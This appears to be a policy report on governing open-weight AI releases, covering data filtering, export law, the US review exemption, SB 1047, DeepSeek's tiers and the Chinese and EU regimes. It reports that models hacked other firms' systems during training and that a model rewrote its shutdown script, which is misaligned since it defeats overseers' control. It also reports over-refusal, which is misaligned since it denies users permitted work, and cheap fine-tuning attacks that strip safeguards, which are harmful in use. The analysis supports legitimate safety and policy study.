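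The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject but did about as well on general tests. The subject was also hard to teach back to them. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights after a small batch of text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

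That is a large improvement, but the attack still takes little work. The models had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack used about 0.06% as much text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in rented computing. The attacker would also need suitable text and some skill, which could be a bigger obstacle than the money.

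Their own experiments gave a similar result for a different kind of model, one that predicts the properties of proteins. Leaving proteins from viruses out of the training data made the models worse at viral tasks, and fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

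Filtering training data more precisely can leave a model knowing less about a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. These comparisons measure how little the models had learned about medicine, not how hard it would be to teach them afterward. In the fine-tuning tests, token-level filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading technique for making a trained model forget.

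In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering of medical text with repeated adjustments during training to make the model worse at the subject. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this safeguard as to undo filtering alone. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If it did, the attack would cost about $1,000 instead of $50, which would discourage a curious teenager more than a criminal group.

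All these models are far smaller than the ones governments worry about. The protein experiments suggest that larger models take more resources to attack, but nobody yet knows how much an attack on a frontier model would take. Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model was about as good at biology as would be expected without the halving.

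Filtering a model's training data cannot stop it from using information that someone gives it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract, the models could answer questions about it. Another safeguard prevented this by scrambling the model's processing of dangerous subjects, but every combination they tested failed when the model was both fine-tuned and given documents. The harm is somewhat limited because a user who already has the right documents may not need much help from a model.

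Filtering training data looks least promising for computer security, the subject that the American executive order covers. A model that had never been trained on material about memory errors would be poor at programming and even worse at defending software. Casper and colleagues list separating such closely connected abilities as an open problem. A reviewer should therefore expect a capable open-weight coding model to keep much of its hacking ability, however carefully the developer prepared it.

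### What export law leaves out

The regulations that Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic generally do not apply to technology or software that is freely available to the public, such as a file on an open website or a library book. A company might therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer but not to publish the same file online. The exclusion keeps export officials out of ordinary scientific publishing, and controlling what everyone already has would achieve little, though the result looks odd when the file is dangerous.

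The Biden administration kept the exclusion when it first tried to control model weights. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which was mainly about advanced chips, put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations on the control list. The rule exempted any model with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced what the rule covered.

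The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, so it never gave the government a working system for closed weights, let alone open ones. The Commerce Department justified the decision by saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by Just Security.

The exclusion is part of the regulations, so the department could narrow it, as it already has for some files that let a machine make a gun. Those files stay under control even when someone posts them online. But a licence for publishing weights would raise the First Amendment problem from the encryption cases more directly than the Fable 5 order did, because the developer wants to publish a file instead of selling a service. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any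 licensing system either way. Judging by the panel's objections in Bernstein's case, those protections would include clear criteria, a firm deadline and prompt court review.

Requiring an export licence would also be a poor solution. Just Security published an argument that export controls would do little about misuse inside the United States and would force developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access.

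### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These are the points where a company can still withhold something: the weights before publication, the servers that run large models, and the chips used for training.

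Weights are easiest to control before publication, when one company has the file, but existing law is poorly suited to the task. An is-informed letter could require an American developer to get a licence before sending unpublished weights abroad. It is much less certain that a letter could stop the developer from posting them publicly, because posting them takes them outside the regulations. Officials who wanted that power would be on safer legal ground if they changed the exclusion for published material or asked Congress for a new law.

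Hosting is a chokepoint because the largest models are too big for an ordinary computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so holding it in memory requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $4 an hour per processor, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume, renting them costs about $52 an hour. Many attackers could afford that, but they would have to rent from a cloud company, which can check its customers or close an account.

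Websites that distribute models can also take down dangerous derivatives. Casper and colleagues note that these are hard to find because there are so many models and people keep uploading more. Researchers are developing ways to identify a model's ancestry from its weights, which might help. None of this affects an intelligence service or criminal group that runs models on its own hardware. American export law may not cover foreign customers of cloud companies either, since the Commerce Department long held that remote use of software is not in itself an export.

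Chip controls act earlier, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train the next model. They can seriously hinder a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint, because developers have adapted their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and the grey market is growing. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute and on access to running models.

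Compute limits do almost nothing to prevent tampering. The repair that used the most compute in the protein experiments took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 400,000 times less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

An American control before publication also leaves out the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

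### What a single approval can cover

Officials cannot make approval of an open-weight model depend on later monitoring and repairs, so they have to use nearly all their influence before publication. They can refuse approval, ask for a worst-case test by someone other than the developer, or require a period in which the model is available only through the developer's servers.

The last option, staged release, gives up the least. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to customers through an API, and later to the public as a download. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the open-weight Inkling models, also favours staged releases in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper recommends asking whether the outside world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. While a model is available only through an API, the developer can see real misuse and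 defenders can patch their systems. However, delay doesn't make the weights any safer if the model is still more capable than what attackers already have when the weights are published.

Approval just before release also comes too late for data filtering, because the developer would have to retrain the model. A government that wanted this safeguard would have to ask for it before training began, which would be closer to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023 than to a check at launch.

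The hardest part is accounting for derivatives, the modified versions that others make from a published model. Suppose officials consider a score of 70 on a hacking test unacceptable, and testers find that a skilled team could raise a model's score by 15 points with further training. Officials should refuse to approve an open release of any model that scores 55 or more, even if it looks safe as submitted. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of lower threshold for open weights. Testers can only guess at the right margin, because they can try only a few of the ways to modify a model.

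Officials could instead require a separate approval for each derivative, but they would then have to review a great many harmless hobby projects, and someone building a hacking tool would not apply. A more sensible rule would require a new review when a company does substantial further training on a published model and releases the result. This would cover established businesses, which have something to lose, but not anonymous uploaders.

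If officials later discover that they approved a model they should have refused, they can only warn defenders, help them patch and ask hosts to stop offering it.

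## The open-weight exemption and its effects

On August 4, 2026, Trump administration officials told AI companies that the new review framework would apply only to closed models. Officials do not expect developers to offer open-weight models for testing before release, however well the models can hack. The exemption therefore covers the releases that nobody can undo. It has probably had little effect so far, because few American open-weight models seem strong enough to have qualified for review.

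### What officials decided in August

The government has not published the framework, so outsiders know about the exemption only from people familiar with the briefing. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, and that open-weight developers such as Nvidia would be exempt. Chinese open-weight models are also outside the tests, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. Axios reported that the framework also contains a clause saying it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

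Nobody has said publicly who decided to exempt open-weight models. The June executive order covers models based on their hacking ability alone, so the exemption apparently came from the officials who wrote the framework. The Daily Signal reported that in the week before the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helps run the review. On July 24, more than 200 companies and organisations had published a letter against premature restrictions on open models. The timing suggests that lobbying helped, but what Huang asked for is not public.

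The White House did not explain the exemption. One likely reason, according to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, is that a voluntary safety review would achieve little because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

The exemption came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, as Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) noted. On the day of the briefing, Hugging Face published an analysis of the break-in to its own systems and counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between July 9 and July 13. Meta disclosed a similar incident the same week, according to Nolan. These accidents happened while the companies were still training or testing the models. An open-weight model is also private at that stage and could do the same damage.

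The exemption may not last. At the August briefing, officials said they were considering extending the framework to open models, and Xinhua reported that an exempt model might face review after a sharp gain in ability. In July, a senior official had not ruled out executive action on open-source models over concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). In mid-October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question. Officials do not appear to have announced any change since then, so the exemption probably still stood in early December.

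The document containing the exemption is unpublished, so officials could remove the exemption without telling anyone outside the government. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open-weight one.

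### The burden on small and academic developers

A review takes time and staff. OpenAI can assign people to answer testers' questions for a month, while a start-up might have to take engineers off the product. A small developer would also struggle to prepare for rules it cannot read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

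This is a good argument for exempting small developers, but most of them would escape review without any special treatment for open weights. Take Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, which Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat as separate components of openness. Its OLMo 2 32B, from March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took

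6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations,

or about an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Nor would anyone have called a model of that size state of the art at hacking. A threshold based on compute or ability would spare Ai2, while an exemption for open weights also spares Nvidia, which can easily afford a review.

The argument is stronger for companies that adapt someone else's model. If a start-up had to submit every version of a large model it retrained for hospitals or law firms, the reviews could cost more than the training. But officials could exempt these modified versions and still review the original.

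American developers' releases provide little evidence about whether the exemption encourages openness. Meta published an open-weight model within days of the August briefings, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. But a large model takes months to train, so Meta must have started well before then. Ramkumar's sources also thought that Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, because they might not count as state of the art. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a year before the framework existed. No American open-weight release has yet gone through the new review, so nobody can measure how much delay it would cause.

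### What defenders and researchers gain

The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the fullest industry case for open models. Its signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses a closed developer might miss. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Fable 5 shutdown had demonstrated the risk of such reliance a month earlier.

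The signatories include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, whose businesses require them to defend software or networks. Many other signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open-weight models, so they have a commercial reason to want more such models.

Tests of GLM-5.2 support the claim that open models are useful for security work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 would be much easier to work with for criminals as well as for penetration testers whose requests keep setting off Claude's safeguards.

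Researchers also need weights for experiments that no hosted service allows, such as the studies that retrained models to remove their safeguards or checked whether knowledge filtered out of a model stayed out. But a smaller or older model is often enough for this work, so academic research would lose little if officials reviewed only the few open-weight models at the frontier and took 30 days over each. If officials refused to approve a model, defenders could lose more, because they would have no private copy of it and attackers might soon have an equally capable model.

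### Whether Chinese models would fill the gap

Supporters of the exemption also expect customers to turn to Chinese models if American ones arrive late or not at all. The June shutdown is a rough test of this prediction. Three days after the order, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) presented GLM-5.2 as filling the gap that Fable 5 had left, but gave no usage figures.

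The shutdown lasted only 18 days, and Fable 5's customers could turn to other American models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models could do some of the same work; Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, for example, found the flaws in Amazon's test. But that doesn't show that many customers switched to them.

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November 30 headline that weekly usage of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign models, and that Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing whose requests were counted, and a count that left out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly would favour Chinese models. But the lead must have begun around the start of May, about six weeks before the Commerce Department's order, so the shutdown cannot have caused it.

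*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), reports that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used around the world in 2025. Price is a more likely explanation than American regulation. GLM-5.2, for example, cost the UK AI Security Institute much less to test than comparable closed models.

An American review would therefore not create the demand for Chinese models, though it could increase it. If the government refused to let Nvidia or Meta publish a strong model, customers who want to run a model on their own machines would have fewer American options. Occasionally delaying a release by 30 days would matter much less.

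### The least recallable releases

Critics of the exemption think it gets priorities backwards, because officials review closed models, which a developer can still repair or withdraw after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the distinction. It argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so the same checkpoint for both would create paperwork without protecting equally against their risks. Tech Brew's point about removable safeguards supports this argument, at least for tests of how often a model refuses requests.

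Officials could run a worst-case test of an open-weight model's abilities before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The exemption takes away defenders' head start, because an open-weight developer can release the model's weights to everyone on the same day.

The reported definition may discourage careful releases. Suppose a company wants to offer a powerful model through its own servers for two months, watch for misuse, and then publish the weights. It might need a review because the model is closed at launch, while a company that published the weights on the first day would be exempt. The unpublished text may address this case, but a small developer that hasn't seen it can't know.

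The danger the exemption adds depends on which models it lets through. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and no American review framework could stop their publication. As long as American open models are weaker than those, publishing one gives attackers little they don't already have. That would change if an American company published a model well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and officials would then want a procedure already in place.

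### The burden on closed developers

The exemption may also be unfair to developers of closed models. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* says that Chinese open-weight models are now about as "dangerous" as the models Anthropic and OpenAI faced obstacles in releasing, yet face none of the same obstacles. The Fable 5 shutdown and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 hurt the closed developers. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone raised a safety concern afterwards.

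Reviewing American open models would barely reduce this disadvantage, because the rivals Free Systems has in mind are in China. Axios quoted one person as saying that limits on using Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately". Such limits could keep federal offices from using a model, but they could not stop criminals from running it on their own computers.

The closed developers have not united against the exemption. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, which asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Both also publish some open-weight models, so they have interests on both sides. Anthropic is not among the signatories, and its researchers warned in September about how well GLM-5.3 could hack.

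### The dispute over SB 1047

Open-weight developers had been in a similar dispute in California in 2024 over Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. They would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, but the attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules.

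Early drafts were worded so loosely that open-weight developers feared they would have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. Lawmakers later limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, but the fear persisted. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might later switch off.

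Responsibility for derivatives was harder to settle. The bill's final version required a developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm. Someone else became responsible instead only after spending at least $10 million on retraining the model. Most misuse costs far less than that, so the original developer would usually have remained responsible. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Even if that attacker had spent several million on a model covered by the bill, the result would still have counted as the original developer's derivative.

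Supporters could fairly answer that reasonable care did not require a developer to guarantee that no harm would occur, and that one who had tested for this kind of retraining might have met the standard. Opponents worried that a court would consider publishing the weights careless in itself, since it is well known that users can remove the safeguards. The bill did not settle that point, so a developer could have learned the answer only after a disaster.

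University laboratories were unlikely to face these duties directly because of the $100 million threshold. They worried that Meta and other large companies would stop publishing the models on which academic work depended. That harm is more plausible than academics having to write safety plans themselves, but nobody can test it because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

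Later laws required disclosure from developers instead of control over their models. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, requires frontier developers to publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not hold developers responsible for derivatives of their models. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law.

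SB 53 did not need an exemption for open weights, because developers of open models can write reports as easily as other developers. SB 1047 caused problems for open models because it imposed duties that continued after publication. Testing models before publication avoids most of those problems, which weakens the case for fully exempting open models from the federal review.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

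The most detailed recent limit on open releases came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which on December 3 published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, which it says help research, economic innovation and outside inspection of models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But it will now approve its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to release for download.

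An outside test from about a week earlier shows why the two decisions can differ. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with the provider's safeguards and in 40% of runs without them. Someone who downloaded the model would run it without those safeguards.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to test every model it might publish without the protections of its hosted service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns it to a tier.

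| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to the best open-weight model or better, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, committee approval |
| L3 | At the closed frontier or beyond | Evidence of an adequate safety margin, kept in an internal record, and committee approval |

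A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. For an L3 model, the company must show that the risk remaining after its precautions is far enough below that line. If the risk is unacceptable, it will not release the model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts.

DeepSeek scrutinizes the weights it releases more closely because it cannot control them afterwards, whereas the White House reviews closed models and exempts open-weight ones.

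The policy measures each model against its rivals, which makes sense as a measure of marginal risk but lets the least cautious developer lower the bar for the others. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, although its hacking ability has not changed. The red lines should provide a fixed limit, if DeepSeek applies them as strictly to L1 models as to the rest.

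Outsiders will also have trouble checking the decisions, because DeepSeek's own staff judge whether the margin is adequate and the record stays inside the company. Liu cautions that companies may break voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The policy is only days old, so DeepSeek has not yet shown that it will hold back a model it would otherwise have published.

### What limits open releases now

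In the United States, companies' own decisions limit open releases far more than approval rules do. The framework exempts open-weight models, and export regulations generally do not cover files that anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose to keep their strongest models closed, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so that they can sell access and keep control of the models.

The threat of government action may still affect some decisions about releasing models. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a company could reasonably hesitate to publish the weights of a similarly strong model, since the administration has left open the possibility of extending its review. Such caution would be hard to detect from outside, because companies rarely have to explain a decision not to publish. But it is unlikely to explain why the leading American developers generally keep their best models closed,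 since they were doing so well before 2026.

Chinese developers' choices are harder to separate from their government's. Beijing can stop companies from publishing weights, and Tech Policy Press infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Developers must also satisfy filing rules before offering many AI services to the public, and officials can privately tell them what they want. DeepSeek may have written its December policy partly with officials in mind.

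Even so, developers themselves imposed the visible limits on recent Chinese releases, such as the delays before the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Free Systems had suggested that China might become more reluctant to publish models once its developers had truly dangerous ones. DeepSeek's policy is some evidence for that, but it binds only DeepSeek, so a competitor can still publish a model that DeepSeek would have withheld.

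## How China, the European Union and India control release

China has required companies to clear many AI services with a regulator since August 2023, yet Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The European Union imposes duties on developers of advanced models but doesn't require them to get permission before release. In March 2024, India asked companies to get permission, but it dropped the request two weeks later.

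| | China | European Union | India's first advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most advanced | Offering an "under-tested" or "unreliable" model to Indian users |
| Subject of the tests | Forbidden content, refusals, training data | Large-scale risks such as hacking and weapons | None specified |
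| Who decides | Cyberspace regulators | The developer, though the Commission can step in | The IT ministry |
| Time | Two months on average in Beijing | No waiting period | None specified |
| Open weights | Publishing them is not a clear trigger | Partly exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk | No separate rule |
| Research | Exempt if the public cannot use the result | Exempt before the model reaches the market | No separate rule |

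### What a Chinese company has to show

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services rather than to models themselves. A company must file any service that it offers to the public in mainland China and that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general chatbots. The measures don't cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank's internal assistant, a laboratory's experimental model and a service sold only abroad therefore need no filing.

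Other rules can still apply. In March 2026 several Chinese regulators issued ethics-review measures for organisations engaged in AI activities, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Providers of AI companions must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

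In practice, China's filing requirement works much like approval, because a company has to assess its service before filing and the regulator decides whether the filing is complete. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement under which a company files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China and its generative AI service with the provincial office. A company that only calls someone else's filed model through an API registers with the local office instead.

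The tests come from a national standard that took effect in November 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, defamation and answers that are badly wrong. The standard sets out these reference tests:

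- **Content:** Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does.
- **Required refusals:** Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should decline. It must refuse at least 95%.
- **Wrongful refusals:** Testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 that the model should answer. It may refuse at most 5%.
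- **Training data:** People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of 98%.

A sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly precise result. A service that would answer 88% of the bank acceptably has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% in the sample. But a company that assesses itself also writes its own question bank, so a good score may mean the questions were easy. Under the standard, companies should update the banks at least once a month.

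China's limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea that American reviewers could copy. Anthropic gave no figure for wrongful refusals when Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier. But the Chinese limit wouldn't help security researchers as it stands, because the questions a model must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and history, along with gender and health. They mainly stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

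China's process has very little in common with the American review beyond its timing. The 31 risks in China's standard do not include the ability to write exploits or help build a weapon. The standard directs companies to look for backdoors in their models and flaws in their own software, but a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could still pass if it gave acceptable answers to the test questions.

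### How many services have passed, and how quickly

The number of generative AI services filed in China grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, and another 955 applications had been registered because they use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator approved 133 services in September and October.

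By February 2026, companies had filed 216 models in Beijing, and officials there had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Two months is twice the maximum in the American executive order, and some companies wait longer than the average. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by almost half in two months.

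Most updates to Chinese models probably don't go back through the full filing process, so a company may not have to wait again for each new version. The standard requires an in-house assessment after an important update. The regulator's notice for September and October lists a change to only one existing filing, although Chinese developers update their models far more often than that.

The regulator also polices services after launch. In July, 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. The same month, China's planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, which could change the whole system.

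### Why approval and open weights coexist in China

In China, a developer can apparently publish a model's weights without waiting for a filing, but a chatbot built on the same model needs one. The national standard, which DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft, defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, an API or something similar. Downloadable weights don't clearly fit that definition, especially if they are hosted abroad. DeepSeek offers both a chatbot and downloadable weights. Its public service was among the 346 that had completed filing by March 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025).

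The standard covers some models that run on a user's own device. Three of the services filed in September and October run on phones. A phone maker has to activate the service through official channels, filter answers against a list of keywords and send security fixes when the phone goes online. Manufacturers can meet these duties because they control the software around the model, but weights released on their own come without that software.

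Chinese developers built strong models, published many of them and filed more than a thousand services under a rule that American companies would probably call licensing. Their experience is good evidence against the claim that a country with any approval rule will fall behind in AI.

China's experience is weak evidence about what would happen if a government decided whether weights could be released based on what the model can do, because China has no public rule of that kind. Its success in open weights also doesn't show that the filing system helped, since low prices attracted customers and companies had commercial reasons to publish their models.

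Any harm from the system would also be hard to see. The regulator's notice gives the number of completed filings, but not the number of applications that it refused or that companies abandoned. Some Chinese start-ups may have given up on a public chatbot because of the cost. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often. If enforcement is loose, the fact that developers coped with the standard is weaker evidence that it does little harm.

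### What the EU asks for instead of permission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of compute poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a large scale. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, so the duty can begin while the model is still in training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In either case, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

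Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties. Every signatory agrees to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. These risks are much closer to the concerns behind the American review than anything in the Chinese standard is.

In the EU, the developer does most of the testing itself and decides when to release, without first needing a certificate or an answer from the Commission. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil-society groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. The complaint is fair, since a developer that wants to launch has an incentive to interpret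 its own results favourably.

The Act does require some AI systems with high-risk uses to pass an assessment by an outside body before they can be sold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for these assessments when a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model. It also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. A company could be free to release a model without a certificate but need one to sell a face-recognition system built on it.

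The EU AI Act doesn't give European defenders, such as power companies and hospitals, early access to models. When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June, it offered them no substitute.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of some open models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that allows only research wouldn't qualify, even if anyone could download the weights.

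Developers covered by the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption benefits models like Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, and since Ai2 already publishes its training data, the remaining duties should add little work.

An open model loses the exemption once it poses systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The EU therefore treats the most capable open models in nearly the opposite way from the White House framework. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, so Moonshot and Z.ai are not exempt just because they are based in China.

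The European Union would find it harder to enforce an order to withdraw a model against a company that only posts weights online than against one with European customers and offices. Copies already downloaded would also remain in use.

Since December 2, 2026, an amendment to the Act has banned the sale or supply of certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The amendment's explanatory text says that safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". It also allows for how a provider distributes the system, and mentions open-source releases. So a developer probably wouldn't be at fault if a skilled user retrained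 its model to make such images, but might be if a simple prompt were enough. SB 1047 left open much the same question about hacking and other catastrophic harms.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models developed only for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. This exclusion protects university laboratories, but it may also cover accidents during a company's own tests.

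### The Commission's powers in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, and finally order changes. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but can require a developer to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

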